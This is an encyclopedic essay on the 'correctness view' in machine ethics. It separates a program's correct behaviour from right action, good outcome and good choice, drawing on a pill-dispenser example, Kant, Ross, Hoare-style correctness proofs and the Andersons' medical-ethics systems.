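# Judging machines by correct behaviour or by moral choice

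## The kinds of judgement and the argument in outline

The correctness view is a position in the ethics of technology about how to judge machines that follow a fixed program. People who hold it accept that such a machine can behave correctly or incorrectly, as a calculator does, and that its behaviour can help or harm someone. But they think it cannot make a good or bad choice, because it does not choose in the sense that earns a person praise or blame. The view matters for how to test a self-driving car and whom to blame when it hits somebody. It also matters for machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines able to act morally.

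"Correctness view" is a convenient label. No school of ethicists uses that name, and the position seems to have no standard statement. Examining it means piecing it together from the work of philosophers and engineers who each defend part of it and who use "right", "good" and "correct" in conflicting ways.

### One missed dose, four questions

An elderly patient who lives alone might have a pill dispenser that, when she misses a dose, can remind her, wait, or telephone her daughter. If the drawer is still shut half an hour after a dose is due, the dispenser chimes. If the drawer is still shut half an hour after that, the dispenser checks the pharmacist's label and telephones the daughter if the drug is marked "urgent", or does nothing until the next dose if it is marked "can wait". This is a pre-programmed device, because its makers fixed both the options and the rule for choosing between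 them beforehand.

The example is invented but has a real precedent. Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, programmed a small humanoid robot for nursing homes, where patients sometimes refuse their medicine. According to Science News Explores' *Teaching robots right from wrong*, the robot may do nothing out of respect for the patient's wishes, remind the patient later, or alert a doctor. An account of the robot in Scientific American says it can choose "among only a few possible options". The Andersons' program derived its rule from examples in which the researchers had marked the correct action, whereas the dispenser's makers wrote the dispenser's rule by hand.

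One Tuesday the patient leaves her heart tablet in the drawer. The dispenser chimes at half past eight and phones her daughter at nine. The patient had told the nurse who installed the machine that she did not want her daughter to hear about her illness, but the machine has no setting for this, so the nurse entered nothing. The daughter drives over, finds her mother feverish and confused, and gets her to hospital in time.

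Was the behaviour correct? Behaviour is correct when it meets a stated standard, and the obvious standard here is the specification, the statement of what a program must do. The specification required a call at nine and the dispenser made one, so the answer is yes. An inspector can establish this from the specification and the call log, without knowing whether the call did any good. (Computer scientists had a technical notion of correctness along these lines well before machine ethics existed.)

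An action is right if it accords with moral norms and wrong if it violates them, whatever the motive behind it. The patient had asked for privacy, and the call violated it. Whether a danger to her life outweighs her wish is a moral question that the specification cannot settle. If her wish should prevail, the dispenser behaved correctly but the action was wrong.

The outcome was good because the patient got to hospital, though this was partly luck. If the daughter had crashed on the way over, the same call would have had a terrible outcome. We can judge an outcome even when nobody caused it. Alicia Patterson, speaking in Oregon State University's *Ethics in AI presentation, S13E2*, explains that philosophers distinguish harms from wrongs, and that a harm sets back your interests, as when someone steps on your foot and it swells. A falling branch can harm you in the same way.

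From here on, judging a choice as good or bad means judging it by the chooser's reasons, intention and understanding, which opens the chooser to praise or blame. Suppose that, instead of the dispenser, a neighbour has agreed to look in each morning. She notices the missed tablet and rings the daughter at nine, with the same results. She may have rung because this frightened her, or because she knew about the patient's wish and enjoys stirring up trouble in other families. We would think well of her in the first case and badly in the second, although nobody listening to the call could tell the difference.

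Someone who holds the correctness view will refuse to answer the same question about the dispenser. They think the machine made no choice of the kind we rate, though their refusal is easily mistaken for a lenient verdict that it chose neutrally or had an excuse. If anybody deserves blame for the breach of privacy, it is the makers who left out the setting, or perhaps the nurse who noticed it was missing and said nothing.

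### Tea, coffee and "did wrong"

People often mix these questions in ordinary English, especially when they use the word "wrong". In *The Good Robot*, an episode of his podcast on human-robot interaction, Bartneck (2020) asked Sean Welsh, who wrote his doctorate on robot ethics, what ethics is. Welsh replied that it classifies actions and states as right or wrong. He said that if someone tells a robot to make a cup of tea and it makes coffee, "the robot did wrong". He then said the same of a robot that has orders to stop killers and lets them in.

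The robot in the coffee case violates an instruction, but it would violate a moral norm only if there were more to the story, such as an allergy. The robot that admits the killers violates both, which is probably why the two cases sound alike when Welsh puts them side by side. When the instruction itself is bad, though, obeying it can violate a moral norm. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, gives Science News Explores the example of a person who tells a robot to wash the stove without realising that a pot of stew is simmering on it. Obeying may start a fire, so the robot would do the right thing by refusing.

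Welsh's tea example fits his wider view. Later in the episode he calls an order to clean the dishes a moral command, though a dull one, and he agrees that pretty much any decision is a moral decision. On that view, the coffee is a very small moral wrong. This usage can be consistent, but a listener can't tell from "the robot did wrong" whether the robot is merely faulty or has harmed someone. Welsh also doesn't mean the phrase as an accusation. He calls the robot "a puppet on a string" and holds himself responsible as its programmer, or the company that hires him.

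Other writers use the words in other ways. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* counts as "right" the uncontroversial decisions that a system makes as intended or expected, which are cases of correct behaviour, and expressly sets aside whether they are objectively right. *Do We Need Ethical AI?*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, contrasts good people with good acts, and treats an act as good even if the person who did it had no wish to do good. Its "good" covers a right action in the terms above, and perhaps a good outcome, but not a good choice.

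Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish these terms more carefully. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies norms and values in general. In the fairly standard scheme they present, right and wrong have no degrees and no neutral middle, whereas good and bad have both. A further family of concepts, which philosophers call fittingness, concerns how an agent responds to a situation. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying "gets things right", but someone who gives the same sum because most of the doctors have brown eyes does not, even though the money helps the sick just as much. Fittingness is the concept in their scheme closest to the quality of a choice. Their "good" can describe an action, so calling the dispenser's telephone call good would not imply that the dispenser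 had reasons.

### Moral responsibility and moral agents

Someone is morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. Vincent C. Müller, a philosopher of technology at Eindhoven, lists the usual conditions in a short essay for AI4Europe (2021): the action came from your own choices, you could have done something else, and you understood what you were doing. He writes that small children and dogs only partly understand their actions, so we hold them less than fully responsible. We can't blame a car for failing to start.

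A moral agent is a being whose actions we can judge morally as its own. Theorists disagree about what this requires. Brey (2014) gives the traditional meaning, in which a moral agent can bear moral responsibility, knows right from wrong, and freely chooses its actions after considering them. *AI and the future of IR*, an article on world politics, describes moral agents as having duties and argues that machines currently lack the "reflexive autonomy" that moral agency requires.

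Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require much less of a moral agent. Their definition, which Knoks and Slavkovik quote, includes anything capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. The dispenser easily qualifies, since its call can save a life or betray a confidence. Knoks and Slavkovik regard the definition as a useful stipulation because even crude machines can hurt people, and designers ought to attend to that whether or not anybody could hold the machine responsible.

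Two people can therefore disagree about whether the dispenser is a moral agent while agreeing on every fact about it. The correctness view depends only on the traditional meaning of "moral agent", which includes responsibility, so its holders can accept that Floridi and Sanders use the term differently.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the case for the correctness view runs as follows.

1. A choice is good or bad only if the chooser settles between options for reasons of its own.
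2. A pre-programmed device does not settle between options for reasons of its own.
3. So a pre-programmed device makes no good or bad choices.
4. The behaviour of a pre-programmed device can still meet or fail a standard.
5. So people should judge the device by that standard.

The argument depends mostly on the phrase "reasons of its own". The dispenser treats heart tablets differently from vitamins because a missed heart tablet can kill, but that reason was the makers'. They worried about heart patients and wrote a line of code, which the dispenser runs. Even if the neighbour worked from a sheet of instructions in the makers' exact words, the choice to follow it would still be hers, since she can see the point of it and could refuse.

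Müller comes closer than anyone else here to stating the whole argument. He imagines a car with the rule "H=1 and M=0: set B=1" and finds nothing in it that we would call a responsible choice. He then translates the rule into plain English: brake for anyone standing still on the road. Readers tend to hear an obligation in this version, although the mechanism is the same. He points out that a toaster runs a rule of the same form, with a button and a heat sensor in place of the human, and has no preference between burnt and crisp toast. An interviewee in Discover's *This Expert Is Looking to Solve the Technology Ethics Equation* makes a related point about a machine that works out the greatest benefit for the greatest number and acts on it. The machine applies its rule without offering reasons or discussing what is right, as a person making an ethical decision can.

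The philosopher Martin Peterson reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He says in Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025) that AI can produce the same decisions as people, "but the causal history of those decisions differs in important ways", and adds that AI lacks free will. His claim covers AI in general, so it is much broader than premise 2, which concerns only devices for which people fixed the options and the rule beforehand.

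None of these philosophers explicitly contrasts "correct" with "good". The closest wording is in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on a software-automation firm's blog, where Masters (2017) writes that for current AI "Right versus Wrong seems no different from Correct versus Incorrect". Masters, who leads the firm's marketing team, is reflecting on a magazine article about teaching morals to robots. He offers no argument about choice, so the post expresses the idea but cannot be cited as an authority for it.

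Step 3 follows from premises 1 and 2. Step 5 follows only if we add that no other kind of judgement fits the device, and the missed dose suggests that others do. We can agree that the dispenser made no choice and still ask whether the call was wrong and whether it did any good. The Conscious Entities post likewise accepts that current robots have no real intentions and deserve neither praise nor blame, but calls it absurd to ban talk of good and bad robot behaviour. A chess computer has no wish to win, yet it would be pedantic to deny that it plays chess. (Some philosophers instead allow that a machine's actions can be good or bad but not right or wrong.) A careful defender can retreat to the narrower conclusion that correctness should stand in only for quality of choice, leaving the other judgements in place. This is much easier to defend, but it gives up a good part of what made the view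 striking.

Some critics of premise 1 doubt that moral assessment must depend on the agent's own reasons, but premise 2 attracts more objections. People do not choose their genes or upbringing either, so a critic can ask why being programmed should rule out choosing when being educated does not. Asaro, in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, proposes a continuum from amoral machines to fully autonomous moral agents, along which robots might move gradually. If he is right, the flat "does not" in premise 2 is too crude for some machines, though probably not for a pill dispenser. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* anticipates robots that would have a kind of machine guilt and correct their errors when people criticise them. It disputes the view that robots can only follow pre-programmed rules.

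The two sides sometimes mean different things by "choose". Scheutz's laboratory built a robot that refuses an order to walk off the edge of a table, but obeys once the experimenter promises to catch it. Science News Explores presents it as a robot that can choose not to act, unlike the roboticist Alan Winfield's "ethical zombie", which rescues other robots from a danger zone without knowing it could do otherwise. But if Scheutz's programmers supplied both the option to refuse and the test for danger, his robot is as pre-programmed as the dispenser. Anyone who counts its refusal as a choice has to explain what a choice requires beyond a branch in a program.

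Systems that learn their behaviour from data raise a separate difficulty. Nobody wrote down their options, so premise 2 does not cover them as it stands. Premise 4 is also harder to apply, because there may be no full specification to check them against. Welsh, however, thinks that a robot trained on data is still a puppet, and that whoever chose the data holds the strings.

### Whose standard?

Premise 5 does not specify whose standard counts. It could be the makers' specification for the dispenser, the doctor's prescription, or the patient's wish about her daughter, which medical privacy law may well protect. The nine o'clock call met the makers' standard but failed the patient's, so calling it "correct" is an incomplete judgement until someone chooses a standard.

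Heather Roff, an ethicist and political scientist at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, says that the human designer of an AI system has "determined what right looks like". She told Carnegie Council (2019) that AI systems are tools, and that blaming one would be like putting her robot vacuum cleaner on trial for sucking up the cat. In her example, a military system doesn't understand what a combatant is but can identify a certain tank with 95 percent confidence, so for that system "right looks like taking out tanks". Engineers can test whether the system meets this standard, but Roff leaves it to the human commander to decide whether anyone ought to attack those tanks.

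Welsh would start with the law of the country where the robot will work, which he guesses might cover a third or a quarter of ethics. He would then adjust for the household, for example by not serving pork in a rabbi's home. Müller's standard is far more demanding. He follows Aristotle in calling a knife good when it fulfils its purpose well, and he applies the same test to all machines. He takes their ultimate purpose to be the happiness of people and other animals, so a dispenser that fully met its specification could still be a bad one if it did not serve that purpose.

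*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that the choice is hard because we have objective, measurable criteria for a good thermostat but nothing comparable for a moral machine. People largely agree on what counts as decent behaviour in many everyday domains, but agreement does not make an opinion true, and the survey notes that much of the world once accepted slavery. Restricting a machine to a narrow domain makes it easier to test, assuming a correct and widely accepted specification already exists.

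A specification can also have a moral theory built into it. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) reports that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, after reading about Winfield's rescuing robot, judged it ethical in a limited sense. She added that its design assumes an essentially consequentialist approach, which judges actions by their results. Checking whether the robot behaves as designed would not test that assumption.

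The correctness view can mean two different things, depending on whether the standard is the maker's specification or morality itself. On the first reading, whoever writes the specification decides what counts as a failure, so the dispenser passes despite the broken confidence. On the second, "incorrect" means much the same as "wrong", and the view differs from ordinary moral criticism only in not blaming the machine. Peterson's current project leans towards the moral reading. He treats AI as a tool, but he wants a scorecard showing which systems align better with values such as fairness and safety, and he warns that this cannot work until people are very clear about how to define those words.

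## Duty, error and program correctness before machine ethics (to 2000)

The correctness view joins two ideas with separate histories. Moral philosophers, writing about people rather than machines, have long held that someone can do what duty requires for a poor reason, so judging the action is separate from judging the person. From the middle of the twentieth century, computer scientists worked out what it means for a program to be correct, mostly without thinking about morals.

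### A shopkeeper and a debtor

In 1785 the philosopher Immanuel Kant opened the main argument of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* with the claim that only a good will is good without limitation. Self-control, for example, is usually good, but it makes a villain more dangerous. To explain what a good will is, Kant describes a shopkeeper who could overcharge inexperienced customers but keeps one fixed price, so a child pays the same as anyone else. His conduct conforms with duty. But fair prices are also good for business in a busy town, and Kant supposes that the man charges them only for that reason. He therefore acts "neither from duty nor from immediate inclination, but merely from a self-serving aim". His action would have what Kant calls moral worth only if he acted from duty, charging the fair price because honesty requires it.

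Velleman, commenting on Kant, contrasts Kant's shopkeeper with one who does not appear in Kant's passage, a man who would like to shortchange people and refrains only because morality forbids it. Both men perform the right action, but by Kant's standard only the second makes a good choice. Kant says that people who help others because they enjoy it deserve praise and encouragement but not esteem, so for him an action can deserve praise without having moral worth.

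A vending machine, like Kant's self-interested shopkeeper, charges a child what it charges anyone else. The shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, because he has the wrong kind of motive. That description does not quite fit the vending machine, which has no motive at all. It fits better with Kant's remark that agreeable results, even the happiness of other people, could come about through other causes, without the will of a rational being. The pill dispenser's telephone call would be one such cause.

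Later in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act according to their conception of laws, which is what he means by having a will. A stone obeys the law of gravity without having any idea of it. The neighbour who agreed to look in on the patient has the rule about missed tablets in mind and acts on it. The dispenser is an awkward case because it contains a written statement of its rule. A Kantian would presumably reply that containing a rule is not the same as grasping it, but that claim needs an argument, which Kant had no reason to supply.

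The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, separated the two judgements by giving each its own words. He considers a man who pays a debt only because he fears the legal consequences. Some people would say that the man did what was right, and others would deny it because he had no good motive. Ross sides with the former. He uses "right" and "wrong" only for the thing done, and "morally good" and "morally bad" only for the motive. He even proposes calling the thing done an "act" and the doing of it from a certain motive an "action", so that someone can perform a right act that is a morally bad action. (Ross's "right act" is a right action in the terms above. His "morally good" is close to a good choice but narrower, since it takes in the motive and leaves out how well the person understood the situation.)

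Ross has two arguments for keeping motive out of duty. The first assumes that if I ought to do something, I can do it. I cannot produce a motive in myself at a moment's notice, so I can repay a debt today without being able to make myself care about my creditor. The second is that a duty to act from the sense of duty leads to a regress. If my duty is to pay from the sense that it is my duty to pay, then I am moved by the thought that I have a duty simply to pay, which the theory denies. Adding the required motive to that thought makes it longer, but it still ends with a duty simply to pay, so the problem recurs.

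In *The Right and the Morally Good*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the chapter, Crisp doubts that either argument succeeds. Sometimes I already have the motive, and then duty could require me to act from it. Against the regress argument, Crisp replies that a theory may require people to help out of concern for others without requiring them to think about the theory as they help. If Crisp is right, Ross has not shown that motive can never be part of duty. The distinction between the words still holds, since we can still ask about the payment and the fear separately.

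Orsi, in *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts*, quotes Ross's view that a man who pays what he owes makes "no addition to the sum of values in the universe". On Ross's account, any intrinsic value in the act comes from its motive. A dispenser that did the right thing every morning for a year would therefore have added no value by doing right, although its results, such as the patient's better health, would be valuable.

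Kant and Ross both show that a right action can have a poor motive. Neither discusses a right action with no motive. Ross's definition seems to allow for one, because it makes rightness depend on what is done. But he is defining the duties of someone who can choose whether to pay, and it would be a stretch to say he thought anything else had such duties.

### Two ways for a machine to be mistaken

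In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replied to the objection that machines would never be able to do certain things. His list of these things includes "tell right from wrong" and, next to it, "make mistakes". He gives a separate answer to the claim about mistakes but not to the one about right and wrong.

Turing thinks that people who say machines cannot make mistakes confuse two kinds of error. An error of functioning comes from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine "behave otherwise than it was designed to do". Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions and by definition cannot break down. An error of conclusion can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A machine in perfect order makes this kind of error if it types "0 = 1", and a machine that generalises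 from past cases will occasionally make one too.

If the dispenser's clock stops and the chime never sounds, that is an error of functioning. If everything works but the patient has taken her heart tablet from a spare packet, the drawer is still shut at nine, so the dispenser phones her daughter and plays a recording saying that her mother has missed a dose. The message is false, so this is an error of conclusion, even though the dispenser worked as designed. It counts as an error only because the daughter takes the sounds on the line as a statement about her mother.

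Another kind of trouble, familiar to programmers, does not fit easily under either heading. A programmer means the dispenser to wait 30 minutes before chiming but types 300, so it chimes four and a half hours late. No part is broken, and the chime is not a statement that could be false. We can call this a mistake only by comparing the program with something outside it, namely what the makers said the dispenser should do.

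### One line of dispenser code

In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces the logic of that comparison through Turing's *Checking a large routine* of 1949 and later papers by Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Hoare held in his paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, that we can in principle deduce everything a program will do from its text. Turing had pointed out, though, that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. Hoare's paper gives rules for this calculation.

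Hoare's paper introduces a notation for claims about programs, now usually written {P} C {Q}. (Hoare put the braces round the program instead and used other letters.) C is a piece of program, P is a condition on the program's state before C runs, and Q is a condition on the state afterwards. The whole expression, called a Hoare triple, means that if P is true when C starts, Q will be true when C finishes.

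Suppose the dispenser also counts out the tablets. The nurse enters the dose in milligrams and each tablet contains 5 mg. The machine cannot cut tablets, so one line of its program divides the dose by five and throws away any remainder:

`tablets := dose / 5`

The sign `:=` tells the computer to work out the value on the right and store it under the name on the left. Afterwards, the makers want the tablets to add up to the dose. The triple is therefore:

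`{dose is a multiple of 5}  tablets := dose / 5  {tablets × 5 = dose}`

The proof works backwards.

1. Start from the condition the makers want at the end, `tablets × 5 = dose`.
2. Replace `tablets` with the expression that the line stores there. This gives `(dose / 5) × 5 = dose`. By what Hoare calls the axiom of assignment, if this is true before the line runs, the condition in step 1 will be true after it.
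3. Find out when it is true. For a dose of 10, the division gives 2, and 2 × 5 is 10. For a dose of 12 the division also gives 2, because the machine drops the remainder, and 2 × 5 is not 12. It is true for the multiples of 5 and for nothing else.
4. So whenever the dose is a multiple of 5, the tablets will add up to it. Another of Hoare's rules, the rule of consequence, allows us to write "dose is a multiple of 5" as the starting condition.

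An engineer can show this for every such dose without running the machine. She shows that the line meets its specification, which consists of the two conditions around it. The line is correct only relative to that specification. If the makers had wanted the dispenser to round a dose of 12 up to three tablets, the same line would be incorrect.

A triple does not guarantee that the program finishes. Hoare's worked example, which he proves in twelve lines, divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction. If the divisor is zero, the program subtracts zero for ever. The triple remains true because it concerns only what holds if the program ends. If the dispenser used this routine and the nurse left the tablet strength at zero, the machine would hang and release nothing, without contradicting the triple. Hoare acknowledged this gap and called what he could prove "conditional" correctness.

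He also stated that a proof depends on someone describing the user's intentions rigorously, and on the programming language and hardware behaving as the axioms assume. Once the program, the compiler and the circuits have all been proved correct, he wrote, our confidence is "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Turing's errors of functioning therefore remain possible, because no proof about a program's text can rule them out.

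### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officials who met to assess the threat doubted the report because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a meeting of physicians on accidental nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm.

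His reason is that people write both the program and the specification in terms of a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that matters. The designers of a system that administers drugs have to model the patient, the drug and the rate at which the body absorbs it. They might treat that rate as proportional to the patient's weight, and they will leave out irrelevant details such as her taste in music. A correctness proof can show that the program agrees with the specification, but not that her body absorbs the drug as the model describes, and Smith claims that nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world. At Thule the program worked correctly according to its model, but the model did not include the moon. He wants computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

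The line of dispenser code also depends on a model, because the 5 in it stands for the strength of each tablet in milligrams. If the pharmacist refills the machine with 10 mg tablets, the proof still holds but the patient gets twice her dose.

A specification can also fail to capture what its own author wanted. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. The programmer proves it correct, tries it on 14, and gets 1 and 14. He then adds a requirement that neither answer be 1, but the next version could return −1 and −14 and still meet the new specification. Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted in a post by egdaylight, attributes "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements. If this sweeping claim is even roughly true, judging software only by whether it met its specification will miss the cause of most of these accidents.

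Smith compares the machine with a soldier. A court martial can convict a soldier of murdering women and children even if he was following strict orders, because we expect him to use judgement when his instructions no longer fit the situation. Smith observes that we ask people to be reliable and responsible, and would never think of proving them correct. In 1985 he thought artificial intelligence was nowhere near producing a responsible machine, but he doesn't argue that one is impossible. He adds that a responsible machine would still sometimes do the wrong thing, as responsible people do, since "correctness and responsibility don't coincide". Here he uses "correctness" to mean never doing anything wrong, whereas earlier he used it to mean agreement with a specification.

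### Four mornings with the dispenser

Suppose the specification requires the dispenser to release tablets that add up to the dose the nurse entered. Suppose also that it is wrong to give a patient a harmful amount of a drug. The two standards can then agree or disagree as follows.

| Morning | Dose she needs | Dose entered | Tablets released | Behaviour | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 mg | 10 mg | 2 | correct | right |
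| Tuesday | 10 mg | 20 mg | 4 | correct | wrong |
| Wednesday | 10 mg | 10 mg | 4 | incorrect | wrong |
| Thursday | none | 10 mg | 0 | incorrect | right, arguably |

On Tuesday the nurse types 20 instead of 10. Twenty is a multiple of 5, so the proof covers it and the dispenser releases four tablets, as the specification requires. If the screen also shows this as the prescribed dose, that is an error of conclusion. If the makers had added a maximum dose to the specification, releasing four tablets might have been incorrect. But a maximum would not catch a slip in which the nurse types 5 and the patient gets too little.

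On Wednesday the nurse enters the right number, but a worn catch lets two extra tablets fall. The patient finds the same four tablets in the drawer as on Tuesday, and they do her the same harm. The program may still be correct, since the fault is in the hardware. Whether the machine behaved correctly matters when deciding whom to blame. An inquiry into Tuesday's harm leads to the nurse, and perhaps to the makers who set no maximum, while an inquiry into Wednesday's leads to whoever built or maintained the catch.

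By Thursday the doctor has put the patient on a different drug without noticing that it is dangerous for her. The machine's motor burns out, the drawer stays empty, and she comes to no harm. This is an error of functioning with a good outcome. Ross holds that a man who has promised to return a book to a friend does his duty if he packs it carelessly and it arrives. If he packs it carefully and a railway accident destroys it, he has not done his duty and must send another copy. The careful sender deserves more praise, but that is a separate question. "Success and failure are the only test", Ross writes, and by that test the machine's failure to deliver the drug was a right action.

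It still seems odd to say that a burnt-out motor did anything, let alone something right. Within ten years Ross had changed his mind and tied duty to what the agent thinks the act will bring about, a view that doesn't cover a device that can't think. It seems safer to say that leaving the drawer empty would have been the right thing for a person to do that morning. Whether it was also a good choice would depend on that person's reasons, as with the neighbour's telephone call.

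A judge who knows only whether the dispenser behaved correctly cannot tell Monday's case from Tuesday's, when it did, or Wednesday's from Thursday's, when it did not. Correct behaviour is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a right action. Checking for it still helps to find who made a mistake and shows which machines need repair. Thursday's dispenser should be repaired even though the patient was lucky, because the next prescription will probably be sound.

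The makers could try to remove the mismatch by changing the specification to "release what the patient needs". Tuesday's behaviour would then be incorrect and Thursday's correct, and the two standards would agree on all four mornings. But an inspector could no longer check the behaviour from the log. She would need the patient's medical history and a competent doctor's opinion. Smith describes the same difficulty in a missile system. People want it to launch only if an attack is real, but engineers can prove only that it will raise the voltage on a certain line. Where the patient's needs conflict with her wishes, as they did over the call to her daughter, even the doctor's opinion would not be enough, because somebody would have to settle the moral question before anyone could say whether the dispenser had behaved correctly.

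## Machine ethics and the correct action without a responsible agent (1995–2011)

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who programmed the nursing-home robot, wanted a specification that already included the answer to the moral question. They helped establish machine ethics as a field, and soon faced the obvious objection that it is hard to see how a machine could behave ethically. Many philosophers think that a moral agent must have free will and act intentionally, which requires consciousness, and some add that it must have feelings. Machines seem to have none of these.

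### Doing the right thing and answering for it

In 2007 the Andersons replied that the objection confuses performing the morally correct action with being morally responsible for it. They granted that responsibility requires free will and intentionality "in some sense", and that it would be difficult to show that a machine has either. But they argued that a machine needs neither to do the morally correct thing. For this distinction they cited a paper that Susan Anderson had published in 1995, whose title contrasts being morally responsible for an action with acting responsibly or irresponsibly. (Their "morally correct action" is a right action in the terms above, not correct behaviour.)

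The Andersons had more trouble with feelings. Anyone who acts morally has to be sensitive to suffering, and in people this sensitivity comes from empathy. They thought that a machine might take suffering into account in its calculations without feeling anything. They added that emotions often lead people away from what they ought to do.

The Andersons also require the machine to justify its action by citing an acceptable ethical principle that it is following. If a short circuit made the pill dispenser phone the daughter on a morning when phoning was right, the dispenser would fail this condition. So would a machine that had learned to give correct moral answers but had no principle to cite. The Andersons compare the condition with Kant's distinction between acting from duty and acting merely in conformity with it. The comparison is loose, because Kant was concerned with motives and their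 machine needs none. Their reasons for the condition are mostly practical. People will want the machine to explain its actions, and a principle can guide it in situations that nobody foresaw.

It matters that the machine follows the principle rather than merely stating it. The makers could record the sentence "I rang because preventing harm comes first" and have the dispenser play it after every call, but the recording would have no effect on whether the dispenser calls. An engineer can test whether the machine follows the principle by changing the principle and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A machine could pass this test without understanding anything, so the test will not satisfy a critic who holds that behaviour cannot be morally correct apart from the intention behind it.

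The Andersons can accept that the dispenser makes no good or bad choices, but they think its actions can still be right or wrong. Unlike the correctness view, theirs requires an inspector who has checked an action against the makers' specification to judge also whether it was right. If the standard is morality itself rather than the specification, the two positions are much closer, but the Andersons still want a justification for the action.

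### A sum for the nine o'clock call

To show that a machine could compute the right action, the Andersons started with act utilitarianism. On this theory the right act is whichever available act is likely to produce the most good, after subtracting the bad and counting everyone affected equally. The version they programmed counts only pleasure and displeasure. For each action, it needs three numbers for each person affected: the intensity of the pleasure on a scale from 2 to −2, its duration, for example in days, and its probability. The program multiplies the three numbers for each person and adds up the results:

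`total net pleasure = sum over affected people of (intensity × duration × probability)`

The action with the highest total is the right one.

Suppose the dispenser used this formula on the morning of the missed heart tablet, with some invented figures. There is a 0.5 chance that the patient is falling ill. If she is, calling will bring her three days of great relief, and waiting will bring three days of misery. The daughter has a 0.8 chance of a mildly bad day if the dispenser phones her and the same chance of a mildly good one if it does not. For calling, the patient contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and the daughter −1 × 1 × 0.8 = −0.8, for a total of 2.2. If the patient's probability were 0.05 instead, the total for calling would be −0.5.

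| Patient's probability | Call the daughter | Wait | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 | −3 + 0.8 = −2.2 | call |
| 0.05 | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5 | wait |

The dispenser executes the rule correctly both times. If the real chance was one half and the nurse misplaced a decimal point, the dispenser behaved correctly but took the wrong action, even by the utilitarian's own standard. A much smaller difference can also reverse the answer, which changes at a probability of about 13 percent. Two doctors who put the risk at 10 and 15 percent would get opposite instructions from the same program.

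The Andersons treated finding the numbers as a separate problem from computing the answer. They pointed out that a person following the theory would need the same numbers, and that a machine that had them might do better. It would do the arithmetic strictly rather than estimate as people do, it need not favour its own friends, and it could consider options that a person would forget. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks machines are especially bad at moral arithmetic, but it doesn't help much with judging the dispenser, because most of what people would argue about is now in the inputs.

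The patient's wish for privacy can count only as displeasure, so if she never finds out about the call, breaking her confidence takes nothing away from the total. The Andersons acknowledged objections of this kind, namely that act utilitarianism can violate people's rights for a greater total and ignores what they deserve for their past conduct. They considered the theory a good starting point for programming a machine but thought a better one might be available.

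### A rule learned from four cases

They found one in Ross, who held that we have several *prima facie* duties, each of which binds us unless a stronger one overrides it. We should keep our promises, for example, but we may break a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. This approach is difficult to program because it has no procedure for deciding which duty takes precedence. The Andersons and a colleague, Armen, built a program to work out such a procedure from examples.

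They chose one type of medical dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and a health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties apply: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm, and to promote the patient's welfare.

1. Each of the two actions gets a whole number from +2 to −2 for each duty, depending on how far it satisfies or violates that duty. If a patient refuses an antibiotic out of an irrational fear, trying again might score −1 for autonomy and +1 for avoiding harm, while accepting the refusal scores +1 and −1.
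2. The program subtracts the second action's scores from the first's. Here trying again comes out 2 behind on autonomy and 2 ahead on avoiding harm.
3. The program looks for a rule about these differences that picks the action ethicists consider correct. It begins with the hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other, which is far too generous, and narrows this until it accepts all the approved answers and none of their reversals.

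This type of dilemma allowed 18 cases, and the researchers gave the program four of them. From these it derived the principle that a health-care worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to promote welfare. As far as the Andersons knew, nobody had stated it before. They tested the principle on the other 14 cases, and it gave the answers that ethicists would give.

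This test is modest because the approved answers came from a discussion of similar cases in a 1989 book by Buchanan and Brock, and the Andersons assumed that other bioethicists agreed with it. Someone also has to recognise that a fear is irrational before there are any scores to subtract.

The Andersons then used the same principle in EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. Notifying an overseer, usually a doctor, takes the place of trying again. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the drug's greatest possible benefit and how long before the patient loses it. As the hours pass, the program raises the scores for reminding the patient and, once she has ignored a reminder, for notifying the overseer, and it acts when the principle favours acting. A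 missed heart tablet would therefore produce a message much sooner than a missed vitamin, whereas the dispenser waits half an hour for both.

Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* explains that the learning happens while engineers design the software, and that they then encode the finished principle in the robot. When a patient encounters the robot, its options and rule are already as fixed as the dispenser's.

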